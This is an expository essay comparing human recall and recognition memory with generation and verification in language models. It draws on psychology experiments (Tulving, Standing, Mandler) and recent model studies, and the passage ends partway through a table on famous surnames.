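# Recognition versus recall in human memory as an analogy for language-model verification

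## Recall, recognition and their counterparts in language models

Memory can be tested by recall, where a person has to produce the answer, or by recognition, where they have to identify the answer when it is shown to them. People usually score higher on recognition tests. Several researchers have used this finding to explain why language models often judge answers more reliably than they produce them.

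Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave definitions to Qwen2.5-72B, an openly released model from Alibaba, and asked it for the words. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations independently, without input or cooperation from other countries. The word is "unilateralism", but the model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, one using its most likely output at every step and 20 drawn with some randomness. When the researchers offered "unilateralism" as one of four options, the model picked it in all four orderings they tried. The model also produced the word in 20 out of 20 attempts when told that it begins with u, compared with 0 out of 20 in a fresh run without the letter and 0 out of 20 in a run with a wrong letter.

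Xia and colleagues call this episode unusually clean, so it illustrates the pattern but isn't evidence of how common it is. The model may have stored the word but been unable to retrieve it, as happens to people. Or it may have worked out which of the four words best fitted the definition, rather than recognising the answer.

### Four memory tests and four model tasks

*Measuring forgetting* (Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert, 2014), a review of how researchers measure memory loss over time, gives psychologists' standard names for the tests. Suppose someone studies a list of word pairs, including "harbour–lantern". In free recall, the person writes down whatever they remember from the list, with no specific hint. In cued recall, the person gets a hint, here "harbour", and has to produce its partner. In yes/no recognition, the person sees a single word, "lantern", and says whether it was on the list.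 In forced-choice recognition, the person sees "lantern" next to one or more words that were not on the list and picks the one that was. The wrong words are called distractors, or lures in the older literature.

Each test has a rough counterpart among the tasks that researchers set language models.

| Memory test | What the person does | Language-model task | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free recall | Produces remembered items with no specific hint | Generation | What is the capital of France? |
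| Cued recall | Produces a remembered item when given a hint | Generation with a hint | What is the capital of France? It begins with P. |
| Yes/no recognition | Judges whether one presented item is the right one | Verification | Is Paris the capital of France? |
| Forced-choice recognition | Picks the right item out of several | Multiple choice | Which is the capital of France: Lyon, Geneva, Paris or Brussels? |

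The first row is the loosest fit. In laboratory terms, "What is the capital of France?" falls somewhere between free and cued recall, because the word "France" is already a cue. As in free recall, though, the question gives no information about the form of the answer.

The last two rows are easy to confuse. In multiple choice, the right option only has to look better than the others. In verification, the model is given one candidate answer and has to decide whether it is good enough on its own. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point to the same distinction in older work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Ranking a true link above a false one is a relative task, while classifying a single link as true is an absolute one that needs a well-placed threshold. Format also matters when testing people. Elliott and colleagues describe tests on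 H.M., an amnesic patient, in which different recognition procedures gave different results, which varied least under forced choice. They suggest that the procedures may simply have differed in difficulty.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for questions with four options, so its results concern what the table calls multiple choice. The "unilateralism" result also came from a forced choice, so it does not show whether Qwen would have said yes to "unilateralism" alone, or whether it would have said no to "isolationism" alone.

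### Allowing for chance

Someone who knows nothing about a subject will get almost no open-ended questions right, but about a quarter of the four-option ones. Raw scores in the two formats can therefore differ where knowledge does not. The usual repair is the correction for guessing, and Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the reasoning behind it. Assume that people either know an answer or guess at random among all the options. With four options, three guesses in four will be wrong. So every three wrong answers imply one lucky right answer, and the scorer takes that one away. For R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question:

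corrected score = R − W / (k − 1)

A person who gets 70 four-option questions right and 30 wrong has a score of 70 − 30/3 = 60 after correction for guessing. For a test with no blanks, the corrected score as a proportion is (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where p is the proportion correct and k is the number of options per question. Here that is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. If this person could also answer 60 of the 100 questions without seeing the options, guessing alone would account for the ten-point difference between the formats.

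Frary shows that the assumption is too simple. If an examinee knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each, guessing among the remaining three yields 5 right and 10 wrong on average, which the formula scores as 5 − 10/3, or one and two-thirds points. The examinee gets credit for partial knowledge that would probably have earned nothing if the questions had listed no options. But someone convinced that a distractor is correct will choose it every time and do worse than a guesser. A model that gives one wrong word as consistently as Qwen gave "isolationism" might do the same on any question that lists that word.

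A multiple-choice score corrected for guessing does not estimate how the same people would score on a fill-in-the-blank test. Frary gives the example of a spelling test. If the teacher offers a choice of spellings instead of dictating words, scores rise partly through lucky guesses and partly because people can recognise answers they cannot produce. No theory predicts how large either part will be, so the only way to find out is to give both tests.

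A model can score well on verification by saying yes to everything if most of the candidates are right. To correct for this, Davidson and colleagues ask about wrong candidates as well as right ones, then subtract the score that the best constant answer would get. If a share α of the candidates is wrong, that baseline is the larger of α and 1 − α. When one candidate in ten is wrong, a model that always says yes scores 90%, so only accuracy above 90% shows that the model can tell right candidates from wrong ones. When half are wrong, the baseline is 50%.

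The two corrections use different scales. If a model scores 80% on an even mix of right and wrong candidates, subtracting the 50% chance rate leaves 30 points. The correction for guessing with k = 2 gives 60%, on a scale from 0 at chance to 100 for a perfect score. This second figure is easier to compare with a generation score. The verification advantage is then how much better a model verifies than it generates on the same questions, after correcting for chance.

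No formula helps if the distractors are implausible. Davidson and colleagues observe that a model can reject "banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London".

### Met before, or true?

The analogy shifts between two senses of "recognise". In a laboratory recognition test, people usually judge whether an item was on a list they studied, whereas verification means judging whether a statement is true. Someone who has just studied a list of false statements that includes "The capital of France is London" should say yes to that sentence in a recognition test but no when asked to verify it.

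The difference matters because of familiarity, the sense of having met an item before without retrieving any detail about it. Familiarity is good evidence in a list test, where the question is whether the participant has met the item, but it is poor evidence of truth, because false statements circulate too. People still rely on it to judge truth. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on how repetition affects belief, recounts an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated the validity of true and false statements, including the false claim that divorce occurs only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, they rated a mixture of old and new statements. They gave repeated statements higher ratings, whether true or false.

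Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and later experiments found it even for claims that participants knew to be wrong. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* cites an earlier meta-analysis by Dechene and colleagues, which pooled 51 studies and found a moderate effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. According to *The Trajectory of Truth*, which tracks the effect over time, the impression of having read a statement before may matter more than whether it was actually repeated.

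A person who is good at recognizing studied words is not necessarily good at judging facts. The human evidence most relevant to verification comes from general-knowledge questions, where the experimenter asks what is true. A language model's closest equivalent to a studied list is its training text, which contains many false statements. A model that accepted whatever resembled that text would do well on a test of recognizing studied material but could still be a bad verifier.

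### The analogy as an argument

With the terms fixed, the analogy runs as follows:

1. People recognise more than they recall.
2. Verification stands to generation in a model as recognition stands to recall in a person.
3. So models should verify better than they generate.

The first premise is a generalisation about people, and it has exceptions. The argument depends mostly on the second, which has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, only the tasks correspond, in that one task in each pair shows the answer and the other does not. This is true almost by construction, and it gives no reason to expect the same result in a machine. On the strong reading, the causes correspond too, so whatever makes recognition easier for a person also operates in the model. If seeing the answer helps a person because it is a good cue to something already in memory, the strong reading requires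 that the model has also stored the answer and has trouble retrieving it without the cue. If the model never stored the answer, the human finding gives no reason to expect an advantage.

The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to memory, and Davidson and colleagues mention two. Verification is usually a choice between two outputs, such as "true" and "false", whereas a generated answer is a sequence in which each step adds difficulty. And in statistical learning theory, drawing a boundary between right and wrong cases is generally easier than learning the whole distribution the cases come from. Either could produce a verification advantage in a system with nothing like human retrieval, so finding one only weakly supports the second premise. Stronger support would come, for example, from evidence that hints recover the same answers that recognition does.

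Three groups of researchers drew the parallel in 2026, and some commit to it more than others. In February, Calderon and colleagues borrowed the terms "encoding" and "recall" from memory research as an explicit analogy. They compare facts that a model has stored but cannot state to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it. They propose that such a gap may appear in any system that stores information under one set of conditions and has to recall it under another, but they do not claim that models have "human-like cognitive processes".

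They also liken their multiple-choice results to the "feeling of knowing", but this comparison seems less apt. The feeling of knowing is a person's prediction that they will recognise an answer. The models in that comparison picked the right option, which is recognition itself rather than a prediction of it.

Davidson and colleagues, in May, go furthest in equating the terms. They treat "factual recall (generation) and recognition (verification)" as a single distinction and cite psychological theories in which the two have related but partly separate mechanisms. They limit this comparison to facts, and treat checking a solution to a computational problem and judging the quality of prose as separate kinds of gap between generation and verification, with other explanations. Their experiments track when each ability appears and fades during training, so they do not test whether the mechanisms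 inside a model resemble those in the psychological theories.

In November, Xia and colleagues made the narrowest claim, that information in models can be available without being accessible. The psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone drew this distinction in 1966. Information is available if memory contains it, and accessible if the cues at hand can retrieve it. Xia and colleagues say outright that what they found is "not a human TOT state" (TOT stands for tip of the tongue). One reason for the caution is that researchers identify the human state largely from what people report, and the models' reports were uninformative. When the researchers let Qwen reply that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it answered "isolationism" again. When they rejected that answer and offered the same choice, it replied that it did not know the word. The evidence for availability therefore comes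 from what the model could pick out and what it could produce with a hint.

People hope to use models to check work, including the models' own. A model that verifies better than it generates can write several answers and keep the one it rates highest, and Davidson and colleagues trace much recent progress in self-improvement and reasoning to this gap between verification and generation. But selection helps only when a right answer is among the candidates. Qwen never wrote "unilateralism" in its 21 unaided attempts, so a perfect checker would have rejected all of them.

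## Why people usually recognise more than they recall

### How large the gap is

The most striking demonstrations of human recognition used pictures. In a 1967 experiment described in *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (Standing, 1973), Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each. He then showed them pairs of one old and one new picture, and they picked the old one 98% of the time. Similar tests gave 90% for single words and 88% for short sentences. Standing showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, and they chose correctly between old and new photographs about 83% of the time. After correction for guessing, that means they remembered about 6,600 photographs.

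Neither experimenter asked these people to recall the pictures, so the results do not show how large the gap is. Standing measured it by giving both tests to the same people. Ten students saw 200 random dictionary words, one every five seconds. They then had 40 minutes to write down as many as they could, and recalled 24.5 on average. Next, they chose between an old word and a new one 40 times and made 6.55 errors on average. A guess between two words is wrong half the time, so 6.55 errors imply 13.1 guesses, which leaves 26.9 of the 40 words recognised, or 67%. At that rate, they would recognise 134.5 of the 200 words, about five and a half times as many as they recalled. Other groups of ten did the same with other materials.

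| Material (200 items) | Recalled | Recognised (estimate) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed words | 24.5 | 134.5 | 5.5 |
| Spoken words | 37.5 | 142.5 | 3.8 |
| Nonsense syllables | 11.25 | 48.5 | 4.3 |
| Photographs | 51.6 | 175 | 3.4 |

Students recalled the photographs by writing short descriptions, such as "Train crossing a trestle", and other people judged whether each matched a picture in the set. Recalling an item may have made it easier to recognise afterwards, but the students recalled too few items for this to explain much of the gap between recognition and recall.

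### Fewer alternatives

People may recognise more than they recall because a recognition test gives them fewer alternatives to choose from. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, names this as one of two explanations that were standard at the time, and credits it to Davis, Sutherland and Judd (1961), among others. In a recognition test, people choose between the right word and one or a few others, whereas in recall the alternatives include every other word that might come to mind.

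Signal detection theory, which models decisions made on noisy evidence, shows how much this could matter. Suppose every word has a strength in memory and people choose the strongest option. The strengths of the wrong words follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The right word's strength follows the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation. Psychologists call this shift d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 1.

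If the right word has strength x, the probability that a given competitor is weaker is Φ(x), the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x. The probability that all n competitors are weaker is Φ(x)ⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − 1) Φ(x)ⁿ dx

where φ is the standard normal density. With one competitor, this simplifies to Φ(1/√2), or 76%.

| Competitors | Correct | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
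| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| 999 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the same memory of a word, a person would choose it correctly from two options three times in four but would almost always fail to find it among a thousand. Correcting for guessing does not remove this difference, because the correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly, whereas here every choice uses some evidence. A recognition advantage that remains after the correction therefore does not prove that a second process is involved.

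The same memory also gives an advantage in yes/no recognition, the counterpart of verification. The person has no competing item to compare against, so they need a cut-off. If half the items are old and the cut-off lies midway between the two means, the person is right Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the time, which is 38% after correction for guessing. The same arithmetic would hold for any system that ranks answers by a noisy score.

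It may not describe people very well. In another of Standing's experiments, four people studied sets of 100 words and two days later tried to pick out an old word from among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 options, shown one after another. Accuracy fell from 84% with two options to 59% with 32, but the memory strength that gives the two-option score (d′ = 1.43) predicts only about 29% with 32. After correction for guessing, the scores ranged from 57% to 75% with no clear trend, which is roughly what would happen if people either knew the word or guessed. Standing notes that this stability agrees with the results of Davis and colleagues. However, the experiment had only four participants, and choosing among 32 words is still very different from recalling one out of a whole vocabulary.

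### Partial information

The other explanation in Tulving's paper, which he credits to McNulty (1965), is that a person needs to remember less about a word to recognise it than to recall it. Suppose someone who studied "lantern" remembers only that one of the words had something to do with light. That is enough to choose "lantern" over "bucket", but not enough to write "lantern" down, since "candle" and "torch" fit just as well. Frary's examinees, who could rule out one wrong option without knowing the answer, were in a similar position.

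If recognition is easier because a partial memory is often enough, the advantage should shrink when the distractors resemble the target. Remembering only that a word named a source of light doesn't help someone choose between "lantern" and "candle". Research on pictures offers some support. People recognise almost any set of pictures well, and Standing knew of only one clear exception, an experiment for which Goldstein and Chance (1970) deliberately constructed items that were extremely easy to confuse.

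Tulving observes that recall and recognition tests should give the same estimate of what a person remembers if both involve the same number of alternatives and require the same information, and that the estimates sometimes do match. On both explanations, recognition uses memory in the same way as recall, but under easier conditions.

### Searching, then checking

Generate-recognise theory gives recall an extra step. A person trying to recall a list first searches memory for candidate words and then checks whether each one was on the list. In a recognition test the experimenter supplies the candidate, so only the check remains. If the search reaches a studied word with probability s, and the check accepts it with probability c, then

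recognition = c, and recall = s × c.

For Standing's printed words, c would be about 0.67, and since the students recalled 12% of the list, s would be about 0.18. These values illustrate the theory but don't test it, because any recall score below the recognition score yields some value of s. A language model that writes several answers and keeps the one it rates highest follows roughly the same two steps.

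Walter Kintsch proposed a version of the theory in 1970, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower proposed another in 1972. In *A propositional theory of recognition memory* (1974), Anderson and Bower argue that the check draws on stored facts about the occasions when a person met the word. Someone who sees "dog" might remember that their stomach was gurgling when they met the word before. If they also remember that it gurgled throughout the list, they can infer that "dog" was probably on the list. Anderson and Bower therefore reject the idea that recognition simply measures the strength of a memory. They think much of it is inference from whatever evidence the word brings back.

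If recall includes a search that recognition lacks, some kinds of study should help one test without helping the other. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, cites an experiment by Estes and Da Polito (1967) in which people who tried to learn the material recalled more of it than people who came across it incidentally, but recognised no more. Tversky (1973), in *Encoding Processes in Recognition and Recall*, found that people did better on whichever test she had told them to expect. Connecting the items on a list to one another helped recall, while integrating the details within each item helped recognition. These results are hard to explain if recognition is only a more lenient test of the same thing.

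The formula also implies that recall can never exceed recognition, since s is at most 1, but Tulving's 1968 paper reports a case in which it did. Mandler objects that people do not usually recall things by generating candidates. Someone trying to remember a woman's name could run through every female name they know, but doing that relies on very different cues from those that bring back the name directly.

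### Familiarity and recollection

Mandler also argues that recognition has two parts. He asks the reader to imagine seeing a man on a bus and feeling sure of having met him before, without knowing who he is. This feeling is familiarity. The reader then considers whether the man is a colleague, a film star or the milkman, and finally remembers that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Mandler calls this second process retrieval. Later researchers, including Andrew Yonelinas in a 2002 review, usually call it recollection, meaning that the person brings back details of the earlier encounter.

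On this dual-process theory, someone can recognise an item by either route. If familiarity alone leads to a "yes" with probability F, and retrieval does so with probability R, independently of familiarity, then

recognition = F + R − FR.

The last term avoids double-counting items that the person would recognise through both familiarity and retrieval. For example, if F is 0.4 and R is 0.5, the person recognises 70% of the items. Retrieval works much the same way in recognition as in recall, so recognition's advantage comes from familiarity.

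Mandler tested the formula on pairs of studied words. The experimenters showed people the second word of each pair, asked whether they recognised it, and later asked for its partner. People had recognised the word 93% of the time when they could produce its partner and 42% of the time when they could not. The formula predicts this pattern if successful retrieval makes recognition almost certain and failed retrieval leaves only familiarity, which Mandler estimated would lead to recognition about 37% of the time in this experiment. But some pairs are easier to learn than others, so a person with a single kind of memory would also tend to recognise the words whose partners they could recall.

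Changes over time are harder to explain with a single memory strength. In an experiment by Mandler, Pearlstone and Koopmans (1969), people sorted unrelated words into categories of their own choosing. The number of categories they used predicted how many words they recalled, but at first it was only weakly related to recognition. Over the next five weeks, its relation to recall weakened and its relation to recognition grew much stronger. Mandler attributed this to familiarity fading faster than the organisation people had imposed on the list, so that they increasingly relied on retrieval even when the word was in front of them.

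He also cites work on people with amnesia. Huppert and Piercy (1976) found that patients were severely impaired at judging whether they had seen an item ten minutes or 24 hours earlier, which requires retrieving the occasion. Warrington and Weiskrantz found that patients who could not recall the word "table" from a list, and were poor at recognising it, could still complete "ta-" as "table" at least as well as healthy people. Mandler interprets this as a sign of preserved familiarity, but completing a word does not require judging whether one has met it before.

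Defenders of single-process theories reply that memories vary along one scale of strength, and that what others call recollection is just a strong memory. Latonas (1980) sets out an argument for strength theory, an older and bolder version in which recall and recognition also use the same processes. Study time, the delay before the test and the spacing of repetitions all affect both in similar ways. Whether recall involves anything that recognition does not is a separate question from whether recognition involves one process or two, and the best-known evidence against strength theory mainly concerns the first.

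### Common words and rare words

People tend to recall common words better than rare ones, but recognise rare words better. Popov and Reder, in *Frequency Effects in Recognition and Recall*, call this the word frequency paradox. It suggests that recall and recognition don't measure the same strength, because if they did, any kind of word that people recalled better should also be a kind that they recognised better.

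Mandler, Goodman and Wilkes-Gibbs (1982), in *The word-frequency paradox in recognition*, tested both sides of the paradox with the same people. Thirty-two students saw 60 strings of letters and judged whether each was an English word. Twenty were common words, averaging 323 occurrences per million words of text, and 20 were rare words, with about one occurrence per million. The other 20 came from the unabridged *Oxford English Dictionary* and were so obscure that the experimenters did not know them. Half of the students also defined the words. A day later, all of them took a recall test and a yes/no recognition test containing the 60 old items and 60 new ones. Half took the recall test first.

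Recall rose with word frequency, but in the recognition test the students correctly said yes to 94% of the old rare words and only 84% of the old common ones. They also wrongly said yes more often to new common words than to new rare ones, so a general tendency to say yes to rare words cannot explain the result. Among the students who had defined the words, d′ was 3.28 for rare words and 2.29 for common ones. In a second experiment, with 48 students and different study tasks, the difference in correct yes responses was much smaller, 93% against 91%.

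In *Déjà vu experiences in healthy subjects are unrelated to laboratory tests*, 206 people took a word recognition test. They recognised 88% of the rare words and 76% of the common words they had seen before, and correctly rejected 79% of new rare words and 69% of new common ones.

The effect of word frequency on recall depends more on the experiment's design. According to Popov, So and Reder (2022), common words typically have an advantage in free recall when a list contains only common or only rare words, and lose it when a list mixes the two, though Mandler and colleagues found the advantage with a mixed list. The advantage seems more consistent in cued recall. Criss, Aue and Smith (2011) found that people given one word of a pair were better at producing its partner when the partner was common, in both mixed and unmixed lists. The cued-recall result matters for the comparison with language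 models because a factual question already contains cues.

Generate-recognise theory can accommodate the reversal if common words are easier to find and rare words are easier to check. Mandler suggests that checking might favour rare words because people respond to the increase in a word's familiarity relative to its starting level. If studying a word adds an amount d to an existing familiarity F, the effective familiarity is d / (d + F). With d = 1, a rare word with F = 1 gets 1/2, while a common word with F = 9 gets 1/10.

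The students in the 1982 experiment accepted only 63% of the old dictionary obscurities, the lowest figure of the three. Taken literally, the formula predicts the highest figure for completely unknown words, because their F is close to zero. Mandler and colleagues had anticipated this result, arguing that people need some sense of a word's usual familiarity before they can notice an increase, but that is an additional assumption. The advantage of rare words also doesn't appear to come from familiarity alone. *Recognition memory across the lifespan*, which estimates familiarity and recollection separately, gives familiarity scores of 0.82 for rare words and 0.58 for common ones, but finds that word frequency affects recollection too.

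Single-process theorists have a different explanation, which Diana and Reder (2006) describe. Rare words may have more distinctive representations, with unusual letter combinations or meanings that overlap less with those of other words. A studied rare word then matches its own memory trace well, while an unstudied one matches very little in memory. A single scale of memory strength can therefore produce both more correct acceptances and fewer false ones.

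This is a good reply to the claim that recognition must have two parts, but strength theory is still inadequate because it needs a separate explanation for why people recall common words better. *The item/order account of word frequency effects* describes DeLosh and McDaniel's proposal that common words are easier to process, which leaves people better able to learn the order of the list. Knowing the order helps free recall, while recognition depends more on information about each item. So recognition is more than an easier form of recall, whether or not familiarity and recollection are separate processes.

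These experiments all tested whether people remembered that a word had been on a list. They do not show that people are better at verifying obscure facts than well-known ones.

### Available but not accessible

Memory often contains more than a person can retrieve at a given moment. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving had people study a list of words once and then recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words on all three tests. A word that someone misses on one test and recalls on the next, without seeing it again, cannot have been lost from memory.

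Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, set out to show the same thing by changing the cues. They played recorded lists to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each list contained 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words, with the category name before each group, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". The students knew that they had to remember only the words, not the category names. Afterwards, half of them wrote down the words they could remember on blank numbered lines, while the other half used answer sheets with the category names printed on them.

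The category names raised recall for all nine types of list, although the difference was not statistically significant for the easiest list. The effect was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where students recalled about 16 words without the category names and about 35 with them, an increase of 126%. Both groups had heard the same recording under the same instructions, so they must have had the same information in memory when the test began. The extra words were therefore available in the memories of the students with blank sheets, but not accessible without the category names.

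A category name also makes guessing easier. Someone who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from norms showing how often people give each word as an example of its category. The words in their lists had an average probability of between 5% and 8%. Even if each student had guessed once for each of the 48 categories, they would have gained fewer than four correct words on average, but the actual gain was almost 20.

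The cues helped by reminding students of whole categories they would otherwise have missed. In lists with two or four words per category, students who recalled any word from a category recalled an average of 2.32 words from it, whether or not they had its printed name. When the students with blank sheets later received the category names, they recalled more words on every list except the easiest, though never quite as many as the students who had the names from the start.

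Recognition tests provide weaker evidence for this kind of hidden memory, as Tulving and Pearlstone point out. The experimenter presents the whole word, so a correct answer shows that the person has stored something about it, but not enough to reproduce it. Someone who remembers only that a word had to do with light could pass. But a person who writes the missing word when given its category name has to supply that word from memory. For the same reason, Qwen's response to the hint in the "unilateralism" experiment is stronger evidence of what it had stored than its multiple-choice answer, because the hint gave it the letter u and it still had to produce the remaining letters.

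## When people recall what they fail to recognise

Generate-recognise theory describes recall as a search followed by a check, which implies that people cannot recall more than they recognise. In 1968 Tulving published an experiment in which people did. In *Recognition memory*, Roediger and Tekin (2020) call his two-page report essential but nearly forgotten.

### Perfect recall, imperfect recognition

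Sixteen psychology students learned 48 pairs of common one-syllable words, such as TOOTH-ACHE, AIR-PORT and HOME-STEAD. Tulving showed the first word of each pair, the student tried to name the second, and Tulving then showed both. Each student repeated this until they had named all 48 second words correctly in two consecutive rounds, which took about seven rounds on average.

Each student then received an alphabetical list of 96 words and ticked the ones they had just learned. Half were the second words from the student's own list, shown alone. The other half were the second words from another list, which had the same first words but different endings, such as TOOTH-PICK, AIR-CRAFT and HOME-SICK. Eight students had learned each list, so every word was a right answer for half the group and a distractor for the other half. Tulving's students could take as long as they liked, whereas in some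 earlier experiments where recall beat recognition, the experimenter had set the pace of the recognition test, so people may have run out of time.

The students ticked 43.4 of their 48 words on average, so they missed 4.6 words they had just recalled twice in a row. Even the best student missed one. They ticked fewer than one of the 48 distractors on average, and at least half of the students ticked none.

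So few false alarms suggest that the students were cautious, and a student who ticks only the words they feel sure of will miss some that they half remember. Swapping the lists does not control for this caution. By a rough estimate from signal detection theory, a single person with these average scores would miss about two words instead of 4.6, and wrongly tick about two, if their cut-off were midway between old and new words. Caution might explain half of the shortfall, but probably not all.

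Tulving attributed this result to the different cues in the two tests. The students saw TOOTH when they had to recall ACHE, but saw only ACHE in the recognition test. Someone who had stored the pair as a single idea, a toothache, might remember it more easily when shown TOOTH than when shown ACHE, which could also suggest a headache or a stomach ache.

He thought it safe to make two further predictions that he did not test in this experiment. Without the first words, the students would have recalled fewer words than they recognised. If the recognition test had shown ACHE together with TOOTH, they would have done at least as well on it as they did in recall. He concluded that recall can beat recognition only when the two tests supply different cues.

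### Producing a word without recognising it

Five years later, Tulving and Donald Thomson made people carry out the two steps of generate-recognise theory openly. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012), which reports new experiments with nearly the same procedure, describes the original in four stages:

1. People studied weakly related pairs such as whisky-WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals, and the instructions mentioned that its partner might help them remember it.
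2. They then saw new words that were strongly associated with the studied words but suggested a different sense of them. In response to "lake", for example, they wrote down six related words, which often included "water".
3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they remembered studying. They recognised only 24% of the studied words they had produced.
4. Finally, they saw the original partners, such as "whisky", and tried to recall the words in capitals. They recalled 63%.

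The two percentages cover slightly different sets of words, because people could recognise only the words they had happened to write down. But the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

This result is hard to reconcile with generate-recognise theory. In the third stage, the search had already succeeded because people had written the word down themselves, but the check still failed three times out of four. With c = 0.24, people should recall at most 24% of the words under the theory, however good the search.

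Tulving and Thomson proposed the principle of encoding specificity, that "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective". A cue works if it matches what the person stored on that occasion, and a strong association between the cue and the studied word in ordinary language is not enough. Someone who studied whisky-WATER stored water as something to drink. When "lake" leads them to think of water as something to swim in, the match is poor, even though the word is the same. On this view, a recognition test gives people another cue, which may or may not be a good one, rather than direct access to a memory.

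The principle is hard to test, because whenever a cue fails, defenders of the principle can say that the cue didn't match what the person had stored. A fair test needs a measure of the match that does not depend on the memory results. *Encoding specificity revisited* attempted this, starting from an oddity in Tulving and Thomson's data. People recognised "queen" and "stupid" more than half the time, but nobody recognised "cold", "light" or "water", though at least 13 people had produced each of them. Perhaps people recognised a word when both cues suggested the same sense of it.

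In the first of these new experiments, the researchers analysed results from 60 students who had studied nouns such as WOMAN. Each noun appeared beside a word with a similar meaning ("milkmaid"), a contrasting meaning ("groom") or no clear relation ("floor"). The students later produced the noun in response to a similar word ("female") or a contrasting one ("man"). Separate judges rated the pairs to confirm these classifications. The table shows the share of produced nouns that the students recognised.

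| Partner during study | Produced from a similar word | Produced from a contrasting word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar | 46% | 46% |
| Contrasting | 32% | 53% |
| Unrelated | 27% | 36% |

The match affected recognition of nouns studied beside a contrasting word, but not of those studied beside a similar one. From all three experiments, *Encoding specificity revisited* concludes that recognition depends both on the match and on how much the original partner led people to think about the word's meaning. This supports encoding specificity as one influence on recognition, but not as a full account of it.

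People can also produce a studied word without remembering it. Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, had students study 24 single words and then gave some of the students strongly associated cues. These students typed a studied word if they could, or otherwise the first word that came to mind, and then judged whether it was old or new. They judged 22% of the studied words they produced to be new, compared with 7% in a group that received no cues. Because students judged each word immediately after typing it, forgetting in between cannot explain the failures.

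Someone who sees "left" may well type "right" whether or not they remember studying it. In published norms, people given the cues from this experiment produced the targets 58% of the time on average, without any study. When Ozubko and colleagues repeated the experiment without the old/new question, students given cues produced about as many studied words as before. Ordinary cued-recall scores therefore probably include some words that people did not remember studying. This is less of a problem for Tulving and Thomson's 63%, because the cues originally paired with their targets were only weakly associated with them.

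### How often recognition fails

Even when people recognise more words than they recall overall, they may fail to recognise some of the ones they can recall. Psychologists call this recognition failure of recallable words. In 1975 Tulving and Wiseman gathered results from 40 conditions in 12 experiments and found that they could predict its rate from the overall recognition score. Muter's *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (1984) gives their function as

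P(Rn | Rc) = P(Rn) + 0.5 [P(Rn) − P(Rn)²]

P(Rn) is the share of all studied words that people recognise, and P(Rn | Rc) is the share they recognise among the words they can recall. If people recognise 60% of all studied words, the function predicts that they will recognise 0.60 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.36), or 72%, of the ones they can recall, with the other 28% being recognition failures.

*Dual processes in recognition and in recognition failure* (Hanley, 1984) compares the function with two extremes. Under the original generate-recognise theory, people should recognise 100% of the words they can recall. If recall and recognition were unrelated, they would recognise 60% of them. The data are much closer to 60%, so knowing that someone can recall a word is surprisingly little help in predicting whether they will recognise it.

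Some of this regularity is an artefact of arithmetic. Suppose people recall 80% of the words and recognise 50%. They then recognise at least 37.5% of the words they can recall, and at most 50/80, or 62.5%, which they reach if they can recall every word they recognise. The function predicts this maximum, so if recall were any higher, its prediction would be impossible. In Tulving's 1968 experiment, the students had recalled every word, so the share of recallable words that they recognised had to equal the overall recognition rate of 90%, but the function predicts 95%.

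So when recall is much higher than recognition, the results cannot be far above the curve, however memory works. When recall is lower than recognition, the results can vary more. If people recall 40% of the words and recognise 60%, they could recognise anywhere from none to all of the words they can recall. A consistent result near 72% would then be informative about memory.

The function also has exceptions. Hanley describes experiments by Gardiner and Tulving (1980) in which the first member of each pair was a two-digit number, or both members were abstract words. People recognised many more of the words they could recall than the function predicts. When the experimenters told people how to link the two members of each pair, the results moved closer to the prediction. The function therefore looks more like a description of what happens when people learn two words as a unit than a general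 law of memory.

### Names with only one bearer

Supporters of generate-recognise theory replied to the whisky and water result by suggesting that memory contains a separate entry for each sense of a word. "Lake" leads to one entry for water and "whisky" to another, and only the second has a record of the study session attached, so a person who starts from "lake" checks the wrong entry and finds nothing. If this is right, recognition failure should disappear for words with a single sense.

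Tulving and Watkins tested this in 1977 with words that have only one dictionary meaning, such as "cactus" and "handshake", and found the usual rate of recognition failure. Muter was not convinced, because there is more than one kind of cactus or handshake. He used surnames instead. Most people in Toronto knew of several people named Cooper but were unlikely to know of more than one named Kierkegaard.

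He gave 24 students a sheet of 96 surnames and asked them to circle those of famous people. Half of the names were famous, and of those, half were common names like Cooper and half did not appear in the Toronto telephone directory. The students then tried to supply the famous surnames from first names and short descriptions, such as James Fenimore, author of *The Last of the Mohicans*.

| | Common names | Unique names |
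| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised, out of all the famous names | 46% | 47% |
| Recognised, out of those the student could recall | 65% | 98.6% |

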